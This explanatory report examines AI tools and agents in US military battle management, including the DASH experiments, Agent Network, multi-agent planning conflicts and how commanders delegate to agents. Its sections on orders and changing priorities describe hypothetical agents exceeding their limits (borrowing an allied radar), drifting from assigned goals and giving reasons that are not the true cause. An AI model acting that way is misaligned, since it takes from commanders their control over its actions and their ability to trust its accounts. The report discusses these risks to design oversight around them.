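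The software starts by combining the available choices. Four routes, five take-off times, three groups of aircraft and two places to refuel make 120 combinations. It then removes every combination that breaks a limit. Fifty might need more fuel than the aircraft can carry, 35 might arrive too late, and 20 might cross the airspace of a country that has refused permission. The software ranks the remaining 15, perhaps by risk and arrival time, and shows the commander the top three.

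Real planners have many more choices to combine. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the Air Force experiments, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. According to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), each approach carries its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling, reconnaissance or the suppression of air defences. Ohlund wants machines to keep many such plans open as the situation develops, although the force will carry out only some of them.

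The software needs data about friendly forces as well as the enemy. Maven Smart System began with intelligence, but Cameron Stanley said in September 2026 that it was expanding into force disposition, modelling and simulation (Executive Gov, *Cameron Stanley*).

The commander does not see the 105 options that the filters removed, and some of them may have failed because of a setting he would have changed. Suppose the aircraft can fly 1,800 kilometres and the software keeps 20 percent of their fuel in reserve. It will reject any route longer than 1,440 kilometres, including a southern route of 1,500 kilometres that avoids the battery. With a reserve of 15 percent, the limit would be 1,530 kilometres and the southern route would stay on the list. A commander might accept the smaller reserve to avoid the missiles, but only if he knows the route exists. The software could show him the best rejected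 option alongside the top three, with the limit it broke.

A filter that applies rules is harder to build than one that checks fuel. Richard and colleagues describe software that proposes two changes to a force's assignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a single unit, so a rule that lets the software propose reassignments would allow both.

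The ranking also depends on how the software handles doubtful intelligence. Suppose one route passes the battery's old site, and flying within range of a working battery carries a 10 percent chance of losing an aircraft. The risk on that route is 5 percent if there is an even chance that the battery has left, and 0.6 percent if that chance is 94 percent. Software that treats the operational picture as certain and finds no symbol at the old site will put the risk at zero in both cases, and may rank that route first. It therefore needs the probability behind each symbol as well as the symbol's position.

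### Agent Network

The US Department of War wants AI agents to do this work continuously. It launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project's agents turn new intelligence into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. It builds on Palantir's command software and uses technology from Lumbra, a newer company, to coordinate the agents.

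MeriTalk reported that the agents would recommend courses of action and would first be used for military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The department's digital and AI office, CDAO, describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. CDAO also describes the project as development and experimentation, which is a more modest description than the one in the press release.

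All of this comes from officials, who promised that Agent Network would not select or strike targets by itself and would undergo rigorous testing. But by the autumn of 2026, the department had apparently published no test results and no account of the network producing options in an exercise or a war. The phrase "within seconds" is also hard to evaluate because the announcement does not specify what the time is measured from. If a picture takes an hour to reach the database that an agent scans, an option that appears five seconds later still relies on information at least an hour old.

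In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the Pacific command was working on a decision tool for supply and risk, and that European Command was developing its own project to use agents. He also said that Maven and a second data platform had compressed targeting timelines in the Iran war "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably cover different tasks, and Stanley did not say how much of either gain came from software that proposes actions.

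The closest public evidence from a real operation comes from U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, though its tools are not officially part of Agent Network. For *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer about software that its specialists built during the Iran war. They made roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks and aimed to have a first version of each within 24 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One app summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that the official said had taken four or five people hours.

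The same official had earlier described using AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access, a real example of filtering options after the situation changed. About half of the 33 tools remain in use. The others may have failed, or may no longer be needed. The official's figures have not been independently confirmed, and they measure time saved rather than the quality of the plans.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports an objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, so Sikka argues that it will inevitably invent answers when a task needs more. Planning problems quickly become this hard. Ten aircraft can be matched to ten targets in about 3.6 million ways, and a model that writes out one plausible arrangement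 has not compared it with the rest.

Sikka's objection has less force against an agent than against a language model alone, because the agent can hand the matching to ordinary optimisation software and report the result. The agent still has to describe the problem correctly. If it leaves out that two of the aircraft are under repair, the software will optimise as though they were available.

Keeping track of the agents may be harder than building them. An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon teams were starting to use agents, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. A month earlier, Stanley had told Congress that the department's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents. He gave examples of agents that searched the US legal code and gave guidance on the law of armed conflict, tasks far removed from recommending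 a strike.

### The first two DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more about its own test series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, and tried them out in simulated combat. The set-ups in the table come from three official accounts: Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* and Henley's later article on DASH 3.

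| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams building tools | Four companies and one Air Force team | Six companies and one military team | Six companies and one Air Force team |
| Operators | US and Canadian battle managers | Air Force battle managers | US, Canadian and British personnel |
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Build a whole course of action |

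In DASH 1, the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then faced a similar one with the new software. Henley reports that, on average, they took about a seventh as long to make decisions with the software as without it. Henley's other figures cover only what the software produced. It responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human ones.

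The crews had already practised on the first scenario when they received the software, so practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain in speed, though probably not all of it. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with the software.

Even if software's error rate is "on par" with that of humans, more output means more errors that somebody has to find. If people produce 100 valid and 25 invalid solutions, software that produces 300 valid solutions at the same error rate will also produce 75 invalid ones.

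In DASH 2, the software recommended weapons in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, according to the Department of War. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Ohlund put the gain in speed at sixteenfold. If both speed figures describe the same tasks, people needed less than three minutes for each, and the software saved at most about two and a half minutes per choice. That saving matters a great deal when twenty missiles appear at once, but very little when staff are planning a strike for the next day.

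Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who gave each solution ten seconds would spend 50 minutes on a single problem, so he would rely on the software's ranking. Collins reports that the tools ranked the solutions by the situation and the commander's intent. Many of the 300 may be small variations, such as the same aircraft firing the same missile two minutes later. The Air Force has not said how many were really different.

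The software in DASH 2 was again about as accurate as people overall, but it sometimes performed poorly. In one case only 70 percent of its recommendations were valid. A single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent, so most of the invalid recommendations had the same cause.

A single underlying fault gives the developer only one thing to fix, but it also means that mistakes come in groups. Comparing several options from one tool therefore gives a commander much less protection than it appears to. The chance that his top three options were all invalid would be under 3 percent if the errors were independent, but 30 percent if one fault spoiled every option for the same problem.

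### The 97 percent in DASH 3

The operators in DASH 3 had an hour to solve problems that crossed several kinds of warfare. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists some of them: planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. People and software both received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets with the chances that particular missiles and jammers would work.

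Henley reports Ohlund's finding that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. It was up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard. The speed figures do not quite agree, since going from 19 minutes to under a minute would be a cut of about 95 percent.

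Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, the incorrect or irrelevant output that language models can produce, but the tools worked from a fixed set of data, which reduces that risk. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A planning tool in a real headquarters would itself have to calculate how a headwind affects fuel needs.

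### Whether 97 against 48 is a fair comparison

The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 percent describes human performance in general. Selecting the highest score tends to overstate a tool's performance, even when all the tools are equally good. Suppose seven tools each produced valid options 80 percent of the time in the long run, and judges scored 30 options from each. The best of the seven would score close to 90 percent on average by luck alone. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between 48 and 97 percent, but a buyer should expect less than 97 percent from that tool next time, and probably even less from the other tools, whose scores the Air Force has not published.

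The winning tool also needed a lot of human preparation. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that its developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. The reported time of under a minute apparently excludes this work. In a war, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the guidance changed, and if that took two hours, the tool would be slower than the staff with their 19-minute plans.

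Ohlund also acknowledged that the scenario was outside the participants' normal work. Most of them knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The material was also new to the software, but software does not get tired or forget details such as a missile's range. The result is good evidence that a tool can apply a large, unfamiliar briefing better than people under pressure, but it does not show how experienced planners would compare in their own field.

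The official accounts do not include the number of participants or plans scored. The 48 percent could be 12 valid options out of 25, and the 97 percent could be 29 out of 30. If each option were independent, the gap would be too wide to attribute to chance even in samples this small. But options from the same crew share its strengths and weaknesses. If there were only three crews and two averaged 60 percent, a third at 24 percent would lower the overall score to 48.

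The accounts also omit who the judges were and whether they knew which plans came from machines. Judges who expected software to be thorough might have read its plans more generously. The accounts do not define "viable and tactically valid" either. If the phrase mainly meant that the aircraft had enough fuel and the missiles had enough range, software would have an obvious advantage, and a plan could pass even if it was too predictable to work against a competent enemy.

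The biggest omission is a score for people working with the software, which is how the Air Force says it wants to use it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She seems to have been describing how complete the plans were, not how often they were valid. People did work with the tools, then, but Ohlund's figures do not show whether this improved the plans.

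Officers' changes would not necessarily improve the results. If officers replaced one in five of the best tool's options with their own, and theirs were still valid only 48 percent of the time, the overall share of valid options would fall from 97 to about 87 percent. If they replaced only invalid options, the share would rise. A useful next experiment would have judges score plans from people alone, software alone and the two together on the same problems, without knowing the source of each plan. It would also measure how long people need to review the options.

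Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force has since begun combining them. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes MASH, an experiment that joined software from the three DASH events, with Space Force personnel taking part and four allied nations observing. Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (2026) covers a later run in May 2026, after which the Air Force reported faster decisions and better teamwork, though Ohlund's team was still analysing the data.

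Another DASH event, reported in September 2026, tested a government-owned orchestrator, a program that lets competing companies' tools run in a single environment. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* says researchers also collected data on the operators' workload. The article gives no new scores comparable with the 97 and 48 percent.

### Sound plans that do not fit together

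Combining tools creates errors that testing each tool alone cannot reveal. Breaking Defense notes that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing an executable plan. If software got each step right 97 percent of the time and nothing corrected its mistakes, about 67 percent of finished plans would have no errors.

The same calculation for people at 48 percent gives fewer than one sound plan in 10,000. That is wrong, since air forces routinely carry out workable plans. People must be correcting most of their mistakes at a later step, and a chain of tools would need some equivalent way to correct its own.

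Some mistakes appear only when the results of separate steps are combined. In an invented scenario from Richard and colleagues, a planning system has separate agents model supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and an orchestrator merges their answers. Each answer can be valid on its own but assume a different timeline or force position from the others. This could happen in an attack on the SA-20 battery.

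| Agent | Its plan | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Deliver fuel to the forward airfield by noon on Thursday | The aircraft leave on Thursday evening |
| Strike | Take off at 6 a.m. on Thursday, before the battery's crew is fully alert | The fuel is already at the airfield |
| Collection | Photograph the battery at 9 a.m. on Thursday, in good light | The attack comes after the photograph |

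A logistics officer would approve the first plan, a pilot the second and an imagery analyst the third, but the three plans conflict. The aircraft would take off six hours before their fuel arrives and three hours before anyone confirms the battery's location.

An orchestrator could easily spot this conflict if it received all the times in the table. However, Richard and colleagues point out that agents may exchange ordinary sentences instead of structured data. The supply agent might report that fuel will be available on Thursday, and the strike agent that the attack is on Thursday. Without the times, these reports are consistent, so the orchestrator could miss the conflict.

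In a traditional staff, the supply officer would probably hear about the 6 a.m. take-off at a planning meeting and object. Richard and colleagues argue that when the orchestrator takes over this coordination, the checks that staff made in their exchanges disappear. How often such conflicts would arise is unknown.

Designers can restore part of the check with a simple program. They could require each agent to enter its times, places and units in fixed fields, which the program would compare, rejecting any plan that books the same tanker twice. Three agents make three pairs to compare and 13 agents make 78, which a computer can easily handle. The program would still miss an assumption that has no field, such as the strength of a bridge on the fuel trucks' route.

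Alternatively, planners could fix one timeline before any agent starts work. This prevents the conflict but limits the search, because the agents can no longer find that attacking a day later would suit all three. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agents search without a fixed timeline at first, then choose one and have each agent plan again within it.

Richard and colleagues note that two headquarters may also receive different plans when they give the same system identical inputs, because an agent's runs can differ. If an air headquarters prepares for a dawn attack and an army headquarters for one at dusk, each plan will be sensible on its own but will undermine the other. The headquarters could avoid this by working from one saved set of options instead of each running the software.

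Planning with allies also has to account for different national rules. In another of the scenarios, each country has its own agent, with its own rules of engagement and chain of authority, and a coalition orchestrator combines the results. Suppose an American plan relies on an allied ship to fire first at an approaching aircraft, but the ally allows its crews to fire only after they are attacked. If the ally's agent reports only that the ship is "available for air defence", the combined plan will have a gap in its air defence because the ship's crew may not fire first.

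US experiments with allied participants have not yet publicly tested this problem. British and Canadian personnel worked with the tools in DASH 3, but the official accounts contain nothing about differences in national rules. Stanley also describes a digital environment that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine, and a shared registry of weapons, training and logistics. Both help allies organise aid, which is simpler than agreeing on a battle plan.

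### The case for smaller staffs

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar and US Army reserve officer, thinks military staffs should be much smaller. He makes this argument in CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, written with Matthew Strohmeyer, and more briefly in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*. He argues that headquarters still resemble Napoleon's, that they have added people for every new kind of warfare and flow of information, and that each addition now brings less benefit and requires more coordination.

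The arithmetic supports his point about coordination. A staff of 200 contains 19,900 possible pairs of people, and a staff of 40 contains 780. Even if only a small fraction of the pairs in the larger staff talk, their conversations take up much of the day.

A large headquarters is also easier to find and destroy. Sensors can detect its radio signals, and Jensen points to the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where artillery, missiles and drones targeted static Russian headquarters. This is strong evidence for smaller, more mobile command posts, but weaker evidence for using AI agents, because an army could also protect its staff by spreading the same people across several sites. Those people would then depend on communications that the enemy can jam, but so would agents running on distant computers.

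Jensen expects agents to draft plans, update routine estimates and play the enemy. Officers would then spend less time making slides and more time asking what could go wrong. He says his experiments at Marine Corps University showed that even basic language models can speed up staff estimates and add creative options to planning.

Jensen's team at CSIS used language models to test several designs for a staff of people and AI agents in three scenarios for a Chinese attack on Taiwan: a blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and an invasion. The team preferred the Adaptive Staff Model, in which people and agents keep revising a menu of options as new information arrives. Jensen reports that this model outperformed the alternatives in every case, across several AI models.

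The result is useful for choosing between designs, but in his summary he gives no scores and does not say who judged the plans. The comparison was between ways of organising an AI-supported staff, so it cannot show that 40 people with agents plan better than 200 without them. A simulated war also cannot establish which plan would have beaten the real Chinese military, because the simulation's designers had to decide how that military would respond.

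The main objection to cutting the staff, which the conflicting plans suggest, is that the conversations that slow a headquarters down also catch its mistakes. If a plan passes through five exchanges between officers, each with a 20 percent chance of exposing a particular error, about a third of such errors would survive. If a smaller staff had only two exchanges, almost two-thirds would survive. These odds assume that each officer looks at the plan afresh, which is optimistic for a tired staff that has already agreed on it.

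AI agents could take over the checks that can be written down in advance, such as whether a unit appears in two places at once, and would do them more reliably than people in a meeting would. People are more useful for catching mistakes that nobody anticipated. For example, an officer who came to the meeting for a different reason might remember that last week's rain washed out the road to the airfield.

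Jensen acknowledges some of the danger, warning that many untrained users treat models as a substitute for critical thinking and that general-purpose models contain more information about pop culture than about war. He wants officers to learn how agents work and how to build them, and the military to test each agent's strengths and weaknesses. A small staff would depend heavily on this training, because each remaining officer would have to judge work from areas that specialists used to cover.

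The time that agents save is also not enough to achieve everything Jensen hopes for. If they halved the routine work of 100 officers who did nothing else, the commander could send 50 of them home, which would make his headquarters harder to hit. Or he could keep all 100 and have them spend half their day looking for flaws in the plans, which would give him a better chance of hearing about the missing fuel before the aircraft are due to take off.

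## How commanders and soldiers divide work with AI systems

A headquarters that adopts AI systems has to decide who can start or stop an action at each stage of its work. In the table, a person who "approves" is in the loop, one who "can veto" is on the loop, and one who gets "notice only" learns about the step afterwards.

| Stage | Current practice | With AI recommendations | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
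| Setting questions | Staff propose; commander approves | Software suggests some; commander approves | Agent re-ranks them as events change; commander can veto |
| Collection | Collection manager approves each sensor task | Software suggests a sensor; manager approves | Agent queries sources and re-aims sensors; manager gets notice only |
| Processing | Specialist identifies the object | Model marks the object; analyst approves the label | Agent marks the object and matches it with other data; analyst gets notice only |
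| Analysis | Analyst writes; senior analyst approves | Model drafts; analyst approves | Agent keeps updating the assessment; analyst can veto |
| Dissemination | Officer approves release | Software suggests readers; officer approves | Agent sends routine reports; officer gets notice only |
| Planning | Planners write the options and approve a shortlist | Software ranks options; planners approve a shortlist | Agents keep revising the options; planners can veto |
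| Decision to strike | Commander approves | Commander approves | Commander approves |
| Adjusting the operation | Staff officer approves each change | Software proposes changes; officer approves | Agent reassigns units within limits; officer can veto |

The column for current practice simplifies US staff procedure, and headquarters that use Maven Smart System already receive AI recommendations at several of these stages. The column for agents describes a plausible but hypothetical headquarters, based on the scenarios of Richard and colleagues and on plans US officials have announced.

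The commander approves the strike in every column, but with agents the strike is the only stage that needs someone's approval before it can proceed. In current practice, other people must also approve the sensor task and the assessment before the commander decides.

A headquarters can also combine options from different columns. It could let an agent re-aim drones without approval, as long as it gives notice, because a manager can turn a drone back within minutes. It could still require an officer to approve every report that goes to an ally, because nobody can recall a report once it is sent.

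In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) advise British and American officials to give machines as many tasks as possible and assign people to work at the limits of what the machines can do. They expect people to remain better at tasks that depend on context, and machines at tasks that need speed, precision or repetition. Their advice comes from expert workshops and existing literature, not from trials. Staffing this work is hard because the limits change with conditions. For example, an image model that needs little help in a desert may need an analyst's help with every detection in snow.

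### Giving an agent its orders

Officers already delegate to subordinates by explaining what they want to achieve and leaving most of the method open. An order to an agent needs the same statement of intent, along with the limits within which it may act, the actions it must not take, the events it must report and the time at which its authority ends. For the route near the SA-20 battery, a commander might write:

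> Keep the northern route open to supply aircraft at acceptable risk. You may re-aim the two drones and suggest new routes. Do not take the airfield radar off its present task, and do not send a route directly to an aircraft. Alert the duty officer if the battery moves. This authority ends at 6 p.m. on Thursday.

A staff officer who knew the commander could probably work with this, but it leaves a lot unspecified. "Acceptable risk" might mean a 2 percent chance of losing an aircraft on each flight or over the whole day. If every flight carries a 2 percent risk, the first reading permits 20 flights, with a 33 percent chance of losing at least one aircraft, while the second permits only one flight.

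The order to report a move is just as vague. It is unclear whether a 200-metre shift within the battery's own site counts as a move, or whether a single doubtful radar bearing is enough to report that the battery has left. An agent that reported every suspicion would send the duty officer too many alerts, while one that waited for confirmation could report the move after the aircraft had taken off.

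The limits also have gaps. The order permits the agent to re-aim two drones but does not forbid it from using anything else, so it might borrow a radar from an allied system and leave a hole in the ally's coverage. The order also does not specify what happens at 6 p.m. to aircraft already in flight or to work the agent has passed to other agents.

Software can enforce some of these limits. Richard and colleagues describe programs that check each action an agent requests against written rules and block forbidden actions before they reach a sensor or another system. A checker could easily stop the agent from re-aiming the airfield radar, because the command has to name the radar, but it cannot enforce a limit like "acceptable risk" until somebody replaces the phrase with a number.

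Without such a checker, the commander depends on the model to follow its instructions, and a model that usually follows them may still break them too often. If it ran 200 times a day and broke a limit in 1 percent of runs, there would be about two breaches a day.

Changing an order can be harder than writing it. Richard and colleagues cite research in which outdated and corrected entries sat side by side in an agent's memory, and nothing showed which one applied. If the commander closes the northern route at noon, an agent may still be planning flights based on the morning's order. If staff numbered each order and recorded which version authorised each action, they could at least find and stop work based on the old order.

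Before the agent starts, the commander could also test his wording by asking what the agent would do in a few invented cases, such as the battery disappearing from view or an ally offering a third drone. Like asking a subordinate to explain an order back, this would expose some misunderstandings while they were still easy to fix. But an agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so a good answer in rehearsal doesn't guarantee that it will act that way in the operation.

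### When the priorities change by themselves

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities as a campaign develops. Suppose it moves the northern route from first place to third and puts a southern bridge first. It may have received a report that the battery is heading for the bridge, and the commander would then welcome the change. Or it may have treated the northern route only as a supply route and calculated that the south is safer. The commander needs the northern route because his troops will withdraw along it on Friday, but he left that out of his order.

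The new list looks the same in both cases. A new priority at the top also produces new tasks at lower levels. If four brigades each redirect three units, twelve units are moving before the commander has worked out why the list changed.

People misread orders too, and a commander can ask a subordinate why. An agent will also give reasons, but even convincing ones may not be what caused the change. The staff could check by running the same decision several times with the report about the bridge and several times without it, since the agent's answers vary anyway. If the bridge comes first just as often without the report, the report was not the cause.

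In some of the experiments that Richard and colleagues cite, agents drifted from their assigned goals during long tasks or when their surroundings favoured a different goal. These experiments did not involve military staffs, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it would be in a headquarters. Richard and colleagues also found no agreed way to test whether a changed priority is drift or sensible adaptation.

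A commander can limit the damage by letting the agent reorder minor priorities unless he vetoes the change, while requiring his approval for any change to the top priority. With each proposed change, the agent should include the new evidence and the part of the order that the change serves. If the battery really is heading for the bridge, waiting for his answer will delay the drone. He could shorten the wait by authorising the agent in advance to divert one drone, but no ground units.

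### Handing over to the next shift

An officer who comes on duty at midnight has not heard the commander explain his order, and she takes over a picture that software has been revising all day. As in the warship scenario, that picture may mix the agent's inferences with its observations. A display could show the two differently.

| What the agent has stored | What it is based on | How the display could show it |
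|---|---|---|
| Launcher at the northern crossroads | Drone picture taken at 10:40 p.m. | Solid symbol with the time |
| Launcher now in the wood beyond | Inference from the picture and the truck's speed | Dashed outline linked to the picture |
| No launchers on the western road | No reports; last look at 7 p.m. | Shaded road marked "not checked since 7 p.m." |

The links matter because inferences build on one another. The agent may infer that the launcher is in the wood, then that its crew will stay there overnight, then that the road is safe, and then that a convoy can leave. If each step is 90 percent reliable given the one before, the chance that all four are right is about 66 percent. An officer who sees only the last step, as a green line on the map, has no reason to suspect this. If the original picture turns out to show a fuel truck instead of a launcher, the software should flag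 everything that depends on it.

To do this, the agent has to record the source, time and reasoning when it creates each item. Richard and colleagues report that developers rarely build in such records, which are hard to add later.

Erasing the agent's memory at every shift change would remove old mistakes but also useful knowledge, such as which farm vehicles keep setting off false alarms. The staff could instead have a second copy of the agent rebuild the picture from the observations alone. The new officer could then compare the two pictures to find conclusions that depend on reasoning carried over from earlier shifts, although some differences would only reflect the agent's usual variation.

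She also inherits the permissions the agent has been given. In a few minutes, she could read a list of what the agent may do, who allowed it and when each permission ends. If every permission lapsed half an hour after the shift changed, she would have to renew the ones she wanted to keep. The half hour would avoid a sudden gap, but people could start renewing permissions without thinking.

### Humans as handlers

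Better displays help people understand a system they may hardly know. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers should get to know an AI system the way a military dog handler gets to know a dog. The handler relies on long experience of how the dog behaves, what distracts it and when it is about to disobey, because she cannot see into its mind.

Wood's comparison also shows why training matters so much. A Labrador trained for hunting will run straight at an object it is told to fetch, while one trained to assist a blind person will first avoid putting its owner in danger. Both dogs complete the task, but someone who had watched only one of them in training would badly misjudge how the other would behave.

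In this model, the handler joins the work before the system is finished. She learns what data the developers use, sees the system's mistakes and tries to trick it. For example, a handler who had watched an image model mistake pipe trucks for launchers would doubt its detections near a building site. In the field, a superior can order her to use the system, but she must judge whether its use is safe and lawful in the conditions, and halt the strike if it is not. She bears responsibility for what the system does. Afterwards, she helps technicians find faults and has some say in retraining.

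Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A fault in networked software can appear in many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake is confined to that dog. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines they should be ready to lose. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. To prevent this, handlers could bond with the program rather than the robot, since the army can load the program into another machine.

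Wood supports the model with an analogy, not an experiment, and describes the account of how it would work in practice as a sketch. Wood also concedes in a footnote that familiarity may not lead directly to accurate prediction, since pet owners often sense that something is wrong without being especially good at predicting what the animal will do. A force could easily test whether familiarity improves prediction by asking experienced handlers and newcomers which of 100 pictures an AI model will get wrong.

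A more serious difficulty is that handlers need time with one system, but the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new models keeps its systems changing. DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* reported that the department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October 2026. In September, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the department was opening military versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its workforce. If a handler needed three months to learn how a model behaves and the force replaced it every six months, she would spend half her time with a system she was still learning.

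Wood's model therefore works better for a drone program or an image model that one unit keeps for years than for a language model that millions of people share. Even with the shared model, a unit could keep a file of past failures and rerun those cases after each update. The handler would lose some of her intuition but would not have to start over.

### Co-learning

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) propose that the person and the machine both keep adapting. The machine explains its recommendation and how uncertain it is, the officer corrects it, and each uses the other's feedback in the next decision. The machine's authority grows as trust and shared understanding improve, and shrinks when the situation becomes more uncertain.

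They turn this idea into a set of equations that track the officer's expertise, the machine's competence, their shared awareness, her trust, her workload and the machine's authority. In their example, the rule for authority is:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, so the machine's authority grows at a rate of 0.18. Maathuis and Cools state that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but the weights in their equation do not ensure this. If uncertainty jumped to 1, apparently its maximum, with trust and awareness unchanged, authority would still grow, though very slowly. A commander who wanted the machine to have less authority in confusing conditions would need a much heavier weight on uncertainty or a fixed ceiling on authority. Another equation, as published,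 makes the officer's workload rise faster as the machine takes on more, although the text describes delegation as reducing her workload.

Maathuis and Cools tested the model on an imaginary cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air-defence network for an hour but might also cut hospital data links. The officer and the machine had to judge proportionality by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. For about the first half hour, the simulated team learned and its proportionality score stayed just above zero. Then trust collapsed, the machine lost its authority and the score turned negative. The score was positive for only 44 percent of the hour, so the plan failed the legal test and the team would have to delay, abandon or redesign it.

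Maathuis and Cools take this as a sign that their model works, but no officers took part, so it is better evidence of what the equations imply than of how officers behave. The model also assumes that military advantage depends partly on the machine's authority, so advantage was bound to fall once the machine lost that authority.

An experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) comes closer to real teamwork. People worked with a robot in a search-and-rescue testbed, and structured co-learning helped them understand the robot, but this did not necessarily improve the team's performance. A military trial should therefore measure the team's performance as well as whether soldiers feel they know the system.

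Co-learning also partly conflicts with the handler model, because a handler relies on the system behaving as she remembers, while a co-learning system changes as it works. If it adapts to a cautious officer on the day shift, the night officer may get unexpectedly few recommendations from it. Separate settings for each officer would solve this but would give the two shifts different advice from the same evidence. A safer compromise would be to let the system adapt during exercises and freeze it before an operation, though it would then learn nothing from the enemy's new tactics until the next update.

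### Soldiers who build their own agents

For many soldiers, small tools for routine jobs change the division of work. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced software that lets anyone in the department create an agent without writing code and share it with a team immediately. The software runs on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and its suggested uses include writing after-action reports and turning images into memos.

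Personnel built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and ran them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That averages about eleven sessions per agent, but many agents could have been abandoned. If a tenth of the agents accounted for nine-tenths of the sessions, the others would average just over one each. By June the platform had more than 1.6 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the Chief Digital and AI Office's *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026).

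Staff shortages help explain the enthusiasm. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation programme, just as the Iran war was adding work. An agent can do some of their work, but it can draw on their knowledge only if somebody wrote it down.

The best field results come from putting technical specialists beside the people who have the problem. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a Pentagon task force that assigns experts to operational units. The task force's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, says his team built an agent in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut a reporting job for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's *Army AI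 Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that the team enlisted the cyber officers to help spread the cyber tool.

U.S. Transportation Command did something similar during the Iran war. Vincent reports that its data specialists had worked in a separate building and received requests by email. The command moved them onto the operations floor, where they could watch aircraft movements and Iranian attacks on the same screens as the operators. One of their first tools searched diplomatic cables for restrictions on bases and overflights, so the political adviser did not have to read hundreds of pages.

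These figures come from the officials responsible for the tools, and none of them include errors. A cable summary that misses one country's overflight ban could waste more time than the tool saved. Still, the accounts suggest that working side by side plausibly helps, since an operator can point out a wrong assumption within minutes.

A unit that builds an agent also has to maintain it. If the sergeant who wrote it transfers to another base, the next user may not know which regulation it relies on or why it excludes certain reports. Each shared agent should have a named owner and a date after which it stops working unless someone renews it.

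### Training and the loss of skill

As software takes over the first reading of images and the first draft of reports, the analyst's job is increasingly to check its output. Analysts need to know what the software tends to miss, which is hard to learn by studying only what it has found. Kaushal and colleagues also warn that automation may not shrink the force, because repairing and supporting the machines may create new jobs.

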